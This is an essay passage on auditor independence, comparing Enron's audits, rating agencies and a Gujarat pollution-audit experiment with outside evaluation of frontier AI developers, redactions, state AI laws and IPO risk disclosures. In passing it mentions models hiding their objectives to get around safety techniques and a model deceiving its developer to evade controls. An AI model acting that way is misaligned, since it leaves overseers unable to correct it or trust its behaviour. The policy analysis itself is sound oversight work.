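Enron also had an outside auditor. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited and approved its accounts every year up to 2000, and Enron paid for those audits. METR took no fee for its work at Anthropic, but it needed Anthropic's permission to do it. An evaluator may go easy on a company in order to be invited back, much as an auditor may do so to keep a paying client.

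### Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services, about $1 million a week in total. Andersen's staff had their own offices in Enron's headquarters, and several of Enron's finance executives, including Causey, had once worked for Andersen.

On February 5, 2001, a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to an internal email from the next day, they talked about Fastow's conflict of interest and about Enron's mark-to-market profits, which the email described as "intelligent gambling". They also thought Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year.

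Andersen had revenue of about $9 billion a year, so it could have survived without Enron, but its Houston office would have found that much harder. The accounting researcher Jere Francis calculated in 2004 that Enron supplied less than 2% of Andersen's revenue from listed American clients but more than 35% of the Houston office's. A lenient audit put the whole firm's reputation at risk, while much of the reward for keeping Enron as a client went to that office and to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the account.

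Andersen's Professional Standards Group advised audit teams on difficult questions, and one member, Carl Bass, objected to several of Enron's transactions. But the Houston team that audited Enron could overrule the group, and the team wrote memos that wrongly recorded Bass as having agreed. Enron learned of his objections and complained. In March 2001 Andersen stopped Bass from advising on the account.

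Andersen also had to check its own work, because it had valued the Blockbuster contract and then audited the accounts in which Enron booked the profit.

Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents in the autumn of 2001, as the SEC began to ask questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its business. Andersen had spent 89 years building its reputation, but the fear of losing it was not enough to restrain the Houston office.

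### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB and bans auditors from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and valuations. Under this rule, Andersen could not have valued the Blockbuster contract.

The partner who leads an audit must now step down from that role after five years. This rule would not have helped at Enron, because Duncan had led the audit only since 1997. A committee of independent directors, instead of the executives, now hires the auditor and sets its fee. An audit firm also has to wait a year before it can audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm.

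The company still pays the auditor, so the Act reduced the conflict of interest without removing it. The ban on consulting may also have mattered less than Congress expected. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors manipulated their earnings more, but several later studies found no such link. The audit fee alone may give an auditor enough reason to keep a client happy.

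There is better evidence that inspection helps. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries, such as China, refused to let the PCAOB in, so auditors there weren't inspected even though they followed the same American rules. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways too, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would be.

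Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in a company's earnings after the PCAOB began inspecting its auditor. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, though this doesn't prove that the figures were more accurate.

Inspectors still find a lot wrong. In 2023 they judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed, and in 2024 the share was 39%. (They often pick risky audits, so the average audit is probably better.)

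The inspectors have had conflicts of interest too. From 2015, KPMG, another of the large audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG's staff then reviewed those audits again before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, partly for this.

### Credit rating agencies

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970 they sold their ratings to investors. Moody's then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

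Moody's began charging bond issuers before S&P did, so for a time the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while different people paid them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared their ratings on 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. S&P raised its ratings most for the bonds where it had most to gain, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

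The conflict became more serious when banks began turning mortgages into securities, because a few banks brought the rating agencies a lot of business and could take it elsewhere. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. That figure doesn't prove bias, since many people with no fee at stake also failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

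Griffin and Tang (2012) came closer to showing bias. They examined 916 securities built from pools of other debts and compared one agency's ratings with the results of its own model. The agency often gave its top rating to a larger part of the security than the model supported. It made the largest upward adjustments where the model's result was least favourable, and the securities that got them later suffered the worst downgrades. So the agency used its judgement to move unwelcome results in the direction its clients wanted, much as AIG used its basis adjustment.

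In May 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, instead of letting banks choose them. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never set up the board.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar plan. Since 1996 it had required its more polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator.

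Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to find out whether this arrangement corrupted the reports. They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules. The other 240 continued as before. The new rules made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
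- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than most factories had been paying.
- Engineers from independent technical institutes went back to a random 20% of the measurements and took them again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports agreed better with these re-checks.

Re-checking even one measurement in five deters falsification. If an auditor falsifies ten measurements, the engineers have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

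Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Overall, auditors under the old rules wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked in the same year for factories under both sets of rules. They reported much more honestly where the researchers had assigned and paid them, but kept misreporting where the factory had chosen and paid them.

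The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. The largest cuts came at the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once it saw true figures.

This is the strongest causal evidence on whether how a company hires its auditor affects what the auditor reports. In most studies, companies that pick lenient auditors may differ from other companies in ways researchers can't see. Here factories were assigned to the new rules at random, so such differences should average out. The researchers could also check the auditors' reports by measuring the smoke. And because the same auditors behaved differently in the two groups, a few dishonest people can't explain the results.

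But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. If the re-checks caused most of the effect, paying AI evaluators from a pool would achieve little by itself.

The experiment also relied on conditions that AI lacks. Engineers could measure a chimney again within weeks and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas two competent teams can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, so a factory was unlikely to get a favourite auditor by chance. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some cover only one danger, such as SecureBio with biology. The regulator could also punish a factory when a report was bad.

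Most importantly, the factories were required to let the auditors in. The experiment changed who chose and paid the auditor, and did not test whether an evaluator reports honestly when it can enter only if the company agrees.

### Who pays the AI evaluators

METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, with a small part of its income coming from advising the European AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the developers it evaluates. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the credit it received for the autumn assessment of Anthropic mostly to analyse data.

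METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In an undated fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers.

So METR has nothing like the $52 million that Andersen stood to lose. Its incentives may even push it to overstate risk. METR exists to warn the world about dangerous AI, and donors who share that concern may find an alarming report more impressive than a dull one. But METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, which is some evidence against such a bias.

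An auditor funded by donations can struggle to hire enough staff. elizabethbarnes explained that METR has to compete for researchers with AI companies, whose pay was "skyrocketing", and that fundraising limits how many it can hire. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Donors might pay for a few such teams, but probably not for one at every developer all year.

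Other evaluators have different ties. Accenture, which was Andersen's consulting arm until the two firms split in 2000, now works inside Anthropic as an evaluator. In December 2025 it had already announced a partnership with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's success. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would probably bar a financial auditor from such a partnership with its client.

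### What Anthropic can remove

*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes METR as saying that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. In this early work with developers, METR was under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

Its terms have improved since, though they still vary from one project to the next.

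| Project | What could the developer do? | What could METR do? |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Keep all findings secret | Tell the developer |
| Joint pilot with four developers, early 2026 | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose | Write the report without editorial control |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Report that Anthropic had these powers and did not redact anything |
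| Assessment of automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | State its main conclusions, and whether they depended on redacted evidence |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Redact information in categories set in advance | Publish findings without a veto |

The veto in the third row gave Anthropic strong power, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic did not use it. They also wrote that they made small changes to the wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments on the draft, but changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review. However, if a developer vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it existed, so a run of published reviews without redactions is weak evidence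 that vetoes do no harm.

The terms of the November assessment let Anthropic redact material but not hide that it had done so. METR reported that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR reviewed the August Risk Report under the same terms, but that time it could describe all the redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

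Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, but the evidence that best shows a dangerous acceleration is also likely to be the most valuable to competitors. Even honest commercial redactions will therefore tend to weaken the public case that a model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish, and noted that the missing parts included its analysis of possible bottlenecks. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

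On October 15, Anthropic announced the new terms in the table's last row. They did not cover the misalignment review that METR published five days later, because METR had agreed to do it before the announcement. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and that it wanted them to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the METR team has Anthropic's equipment, desks in its offices, and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors.

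The new terms replace a general right to redact with a list of categories, which makes it harder to remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing. However, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic decides whether a passage fits a category. Because "commercially sensitive" is such a broad category, the company could keep nearly as much power to redact as before.

A developer can also leave evidence out of its report before any reviewer sees the draft. Anthropic's February Risk Report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the company did not publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

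### Has the need for access made METR lenient?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to follow the rules for financial auditors, who may not examine people they have lived with or dated.

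The complaint about staff numbers is hard to dismiss. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, whereas one supervisor alone had about 65 resident examiners at JPMorgan. The complaint about social ties is also fair. Most people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them or know people who do, and METR's founder came from OpenAI. METR hires from the same pool as the developers, so an evaluator may hope to work one day for the company they are evaluating. In accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses this problem with a one-year wait, but no law imposes one on AI evaluators.

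Working inside a company can also change how an evaluator sees it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim's report described examiners who deferred to the banks they worked in and avoided confrontation. The banks did not pay those examiners and could not keep them out. A legal right of access still doesn't guarantee a tough examiner.

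METR's record at Anthropic is better than Gyges's argument would predict. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that the company's February report did not support its own conclusion. METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and told readers to rely on the first. Anthropic could have invited a friendlier evaluator, but three months later it gave METR much deeper access.

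But neither of METR's reviews of automated research disputed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither gave the company a reason to withdraw a model. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who reported that a model on sale was too dangerous to sell.

A friendly arrangement is also limited in what it can detect. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk in 2025, it saw both the full and redacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review were revised several times. That process can greatly improve an honest report, but METR conceded at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

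### Evaluators at other developers

METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation and risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the joint pilot in early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and then a public one. Each company could approve which of its secrets appeared in the public version. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, none of the redactions were important to its conclusions.

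This makes METR less dependent on any one developer than Andersen's Houston office was on Enron, which no other client could have replaced. If Anthropic denied METR access, METR could still study OpenAI, Google and Meta, and readers would notice Anthropic's absence.

The pilot also shows that a developer can sometimes let an evaluator publish without removing the key evidence. The November assessment went much deeper into how Anthropic trains its models, so more of it was understandably secret, but readers of the report have to take more on trust.

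In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) argues that evaluators have this problem too, because outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one when evaluators publish only a verdict. Cotra also argues that developers find it harder to get away with a soft evaluator if evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods. METR tried to explain its own in its report on the Hugging Face break-in, which included a methods appendix but not the prompts or code.

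### Remedies for money and remedies for access

Andersen could see almost anything it wanted at Enron, so a right of access would have done little for Enron's shareholders. Paying auditors from a central fund would not have restored any text to the November report, because METR had no fee from Anthropic to lose.

Where the danger is that payment will bias the evaluator, the Gujarat rules are the best model. Each developer could pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to assign evaluators and have a second team re-check part of their work. The cost would be trivial, since even a share of $5 million a year would be less than 0.01% of what Anthropic raised when it went public. There are too few qualified evaluators to assign them fully at random, but developers would at least no longer choose their own. A developer should also not be able to buy other services from its evaluator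 or sell its products through it.

Auditor independence will matter more as audits become compulsory, starting with Illinois in 2028. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, they will recreate Enron's arrangement with Andersen, in a field with no equivalent of the PCAOB.

Re-checks would also require more access than most evaluators have. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, points out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Testing the model alone may miss abilities it gains from the software around it. A second team would need to see the whole system, which creates another chance for a leak.

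When the danger is that the firm controls access, the most reliable remedy is a legal right to enter, like the one bank examiners have. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a model for its own experts. Without such a law, a developer could sign a contract that guarantees access for several years and bars the developer from ending the arrangement over an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's current promise has no public guarantee of this kind.

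Redactions need a separate remedy, because an evaluator with full access may still not be able to publish what it saw. Someone other than the developer could decide whether a passage fits one of the agreed categories. The full report could also go confidentially to a public authority with the power to act on it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers read METR's missing evidence without giving it to competitors.

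Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside developers, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence. Anthropic has more experience with such arrangements than anyone else, but these evaluators would also examine Anthropic itself.

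## Does disclosure keep estimates honest?

An auditor sees a company's evidence in private. Disclosure rules are meant to give everyone else enough of that evidence to judge for themselves. Every year, Enron published notes explaining its accounts. The notes in its report for 2000 contained enough to alarm a few careful readers, but not enough for them to work out what was wrong.

### What Enron's notes revealed and concealed

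One note described deals with partnerships run by "a senior officer of Enron" (Fastow). Enron had put about $1.2 billion of assets, including its own shares and rights to more, into new entities known as the Raptors. The note disclosed that these entities had agreed to hedge about $2.1 billion of investments and other assets, and that Enron had booked roughly $500 million of revenue from the hedges. A reader who put these facts together could have suspected that Enron was hedging its investments with its own stock.

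But Enron did not explain in the note what would happen to the hedges if its share price fell, or how much Fastow was earning. It assured readers that management thought the terms reasonable compared with what unrelated parties might have agreed. The Powers committee later called Enron's disclosures "obtuse".

Enron was even vaguer about its valuations. It listed the value of its trading contracts by commodity and described the prices behind them as "management's best estimate", informed by market quotations and other factors. It did not show which contracts it could value using exchange prices and which relied on its own guesses about prices many years ahead, and it published none of those guesses.

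Enron's accounts let readers estimate how much of its profit was unrealized. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal reported that Enron would have lost money in the second quarter without unrealized gains. Jim Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), saw the article, studied Enron's filings and began betting against the company that November. He later told Congress that his fund's staff had repeatedly read the notes on Enron's partnerships without working out how the partnerships affected its finances. Most investors did not react, and the shares ended 2000 above $80, near their peak.

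### What companies must disclose about Level 3 assets

Today's rules would have forced Enron to publish more. ASC 820, the American standard on fair value, and IFRS 13, the international one, require a company to describe how it values its Level 3 assets and to disclose any change of method and the reason for it. The company must also give figures for the important unobservable inputs. Listed American companies generally report the range and weighted average of each input.

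If a bank discloses that it used discount rates of 6% to 25%, the range usually reflects different rates for different assets and doesn't show how unsure the bank was of any one rate. IFRS 13 addresses this uncertainty more directly by requiring a company to publish the effect of another reasonable assumption if it would significantly change the value of a financial asset. For the 20-year contract worth $98.2 million at a discount rate of 8%, the company might disclose that the value would be $106 million at 7% and $91 million at 9%. American rules require companies only to describe such effects in words.

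A company must also reconcile the opening and closing values of its Level 3 assets for the period. Suppose that at the end of the first year, the firm with the 20-year contract raises its forecast for years 6 to 20 from $10 million to $12 million.

| Level 3 assets | $ million |
|---|---|
| Value at start of year | 98.2 |
| Gains recorded in profit | 20.4 |
| Cash received | −10.0 |
| Value at end of year | 108.6 |

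The firm has booked twice as much profit as it received in cash. A reader who knows the 8% discount rate can also work out that the contract should gain about $8 million in a year because its payments are now closer, so the other $12 million or so must have come from a new assumption. This is much harder to work out for real companies, which combine many assets in one table. Enron could have hidden the Eli Lilly contract among hundreds of others. A better table also would not have revealed Enron's secret promises to Fastow's partnerships.

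### Do investors discount these values?

Companies have a reason to make their estimates more credible if investors pay less for values they can't check. In 2010, Chang Joon Song, Wayne Thomas and Han Yi tested whether investors do, using American banks' quarterly reports from 2008. They estimated how much a bank's share price rose with each extra dollar of assets at each level of the fair value hierarchy, and found that investors valued a dollar of Level 1 or Level 2 assets more highly than a dollar of Level 3 assets.

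The discount was smaller at banks with stronger governance, judged by such measures as the board's independence, the audit committee's financial expertise and the size of the audit firm's local office. So investors seem to have cared who was checking the estimates. But well-governed banks may also have owned better assets, and 2008 was an unusual year. Beng Wee Goh and colleagues found in 2015 that the discount shrank as markets recovered.

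Investors may discount banks' Level 3 assets for reasons other than suspected bias. The assets are harder to sell, and banks that held many of them may have had other problems. Alastair Lawrence, Subprasiri Siriviriyakul and Richard Sloan avoided much of this problem in 2016 by studying closed-end funds, whose assets are nearly all investments at fair value. They found that investors valued the funds' Level 3 assets about as highly as their other assets. Much of the discount at banks may therefore reflect the banks themselves rather than their Level 3 assets.

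Better disclosure seems to help. In 2017 Sung Gon Chung and colleagues found that investors put a higher value on companies' Level 3 assets when the companies voluntarily explained how they checked their fair values, for example by using outside prices. The companies chose whether to explain, so those with the most reliable estimates may have been the most willing to do so.

Even a justified discount can be unfair if investors can't tell which firms inflate their estimates. Suppose two firms each report an asset at $100 million, but one has inflated its figure from $70 million. If investors pay $85 million for either asset, the honest firm loses $15 million and the other gains $15 million. The honest firm then has a reason to inflate its next estimate too.

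An investor who distrusts a bank's estimates can pay less for its shares, but the public has no similar protection against an AI developer's poor judgement about risk thresholds. A disclosure rule for AI therefore needs someone else, such as a regulator or a court, to act on what the developer discloses.

### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, much as a company must explain a new valuation method.

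When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

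The public sees less of what happens before release. Developers must send California a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but these summaries are confidential. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments removed them from public disclosure. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

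Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might not have to be reported. After that incident, OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

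New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law borrow much of this design. New York's law also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits required from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
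| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois audit gives the public more information. According to Skadden, the auditor must explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from transparency to independent verification.

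There is a good case for starting with transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and lets government bodies check their claims. The evidence companies disclose can inform later laws. But this works only if developers' frameworks commit them to something that others can check.

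### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its framework for SB 53. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It defines risk tiers from 1 to 3 for three of these. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

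The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, September 14, 2026). Its main complaint was that OpenAI had not published a required assessment of loss of control, a danger OpenAI had recently been warning about. Tyler Johnston, the nonprofit's founder, pointed out that a company can choose its own rules under SB 53 but then has to follow them.

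OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, under which it had published assessments of these models.

The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company some discretion. It commits OpenAI to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Under the framework, OpenAI reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but does not explicitly promise to publish them. The framework defines no tiers for manipulation and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

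The missing tier hardly matters for cyberattacks, because Tier 3 is defined almost the same way as the Critical threshold in the older Preparedness Framework. Anyone who knew that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical could work out the tier. The omission matters more for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category, although its threshold for AI research covers part of the danger. According to the new framework, OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control.

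The complaint is stronger than an argument about missing labels, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of the assessments it carries out under its framework, whether or not the framework promises to publish a tier. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it didn't assess that risk, it needs to explain why an assessment wasn't appropriate or practicable. OpenAI could argue that the safety tests in its system cards already cover the subject, and a court would have to decide whether they are enough.

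The two sides had argued about wording before. In February the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI therefore settled what its own rule meant as it released a model that the rule might have constrained.

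SB 53 rewards vague wording because it can punish a developer for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Some of the low scores reflect how new the field is, and companies have since revised their frameworks. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so all twelve could have committed to more.

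A developer can also keep its stricter promises out of the document that the law enforces. OpenAI has a legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which it says sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Nathan Calvin has accused Anthropic of being the first to write a weaker compliance framework of this kind, with no binding rules on internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility. A false statement about the voluntary policy could still violate SB 53, but failing to follow the policy might not.

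The fines are also tiny for companies of this size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### When a developer sells shares

Securities law can expose a developer to much larger losses than SB 53's fines. On November 18, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, took effect the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought those shares can sue over a material misstatement or misleading omission in that filing without proving that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone. If the misstatement or omission caused them to lose 10% of the price, they could claim about $8.1 billion, over 8,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

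A threshold judgement is partly an opinion, and American courts treat opinions differently from facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer. A developer that tells investors its models are below a threshold could mislead them in the same way if it omits that most of its own experts disagreed.

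Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure their alignment. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

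These are serious admissions, but companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Readers also can't learn from a general warning how close a particular model is to a threshold. Employees' public statements may put more pressure on a company to be specific. The State of AI argued that playing down the danger could leave Anthropic exposed if one of its alignment leads had publicly contradicted the filing.

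Securities law also protects investors rather than the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus to cover them. If a developer understates a danger and its share price rises, its investors have no loss to sue over, however much risk the public bears. And if a disaster bankrupts the developer, there may be little left to claim. Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion, but most of it came from the banks that had helped the company.

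### A disclosure note for a threshold judgement

A better rule would use the format of a Level 3 note, so that a developer could not choose which uncertainties to mention. The draft below applies it to Anthropic's August 2026 judgement that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. The draft uses what Anthropic and METR have made public, and the letters stand for figures that Anthropic would have to supply.

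| Item | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Threshold not crossed. The company is less confident of this than in its last report. |
| Estimate and range | AI has sped up research by a factor just below 2. One leading indicator gives 1.97. Reasonable estimates run from A to B, so the true figure could be above the threshold of 2. |
| What would change the answer | A 1.5% rise in the leading indicator would bring it to 2. |
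| Inputs that rest on staff opinion | C staff estimated how much AI speeds up their work. Their answers ranged from D to E. The company questioned F of them again, and G changed their answers. |
| Changes since the last report | The threshold no longer refers to replacing an entry-level researcher. Under the old definition, the answer would be H. |
| Internal dissent | I of the J people who assessed the evidence thought the models had crossed the threshold. Their main reason was K. |
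| Redactions | The company withheld L, to avoid helping competitors. An outside reviewer who read it thinks it makes a crossing more likely, less likely or neither. |

The estimate and its range matter most when a model is as close to a threshold as it was here. The range should show how this one judgement changes under other reasonable assumptions, following IFRS 13's approach. A range of inputs across several models would not show this.

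Applying the old definition for one more report would show whether a model stayed below the threshold because of its abilities or because the developer had moved the threshold. This would take very little work, since the developer has usually just run the relevant tests. The SEC's staff asked Enron for a similar comparison in 1991.

If a company plans to publish the number of employees who disagree, managers may press them to agree or choose assessors who already do. Holding an anonymous vote before any discussion would reduce this risk. The note should also give the number of people who changed their answers when the company questioned them again. With that number, readers in February would have known how Anthropic followed up its staff survey.

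Developers will worry that such precise figures would help competitors or give lawyers something to quote. The data behind an estimate could help competitors, but a single speed-up factor reveals little about how a company achieved it. Disclosure may reduce the legal risk rather than add to it. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and under *Omnicare* a company is safer when it discloses the basis for its opinion. It is also harder to accuse a developer of hiding its range of estimates or dissenting views if it has published them.

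The note would still depend on honest entries. A developer could choose a narrow range or describe a serious objection as minor, just as AIG could describe its basis adjustment in a footnote. An auditor with full access should therefore check each entry against the developer's internal records, including those withheld from the public.

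## Can a threshold judgement be tested, and what if it cannot?

Even if every entry in such a note is honest, the judgement may be wrong. Valuation errors usually become clear with time, because by year 20 the worth of a 20-year contract is known. But a developer that wrongly places a model below a threshold may find out through a catastrophe, or may never find out because nobody happened to misuse the model or because other safeguards held.

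The opposite mistake, overestimating the risk, is also hard to detect. If a developer declares a model dangerous, adds protections and then sees no harm for a year, the protections may have worked or they may have been unnecessary. The comparison with accounting is weakest here. Auditors and public authorities have the same problem, since they can't look up the answer either.

### Other limits of the comparison

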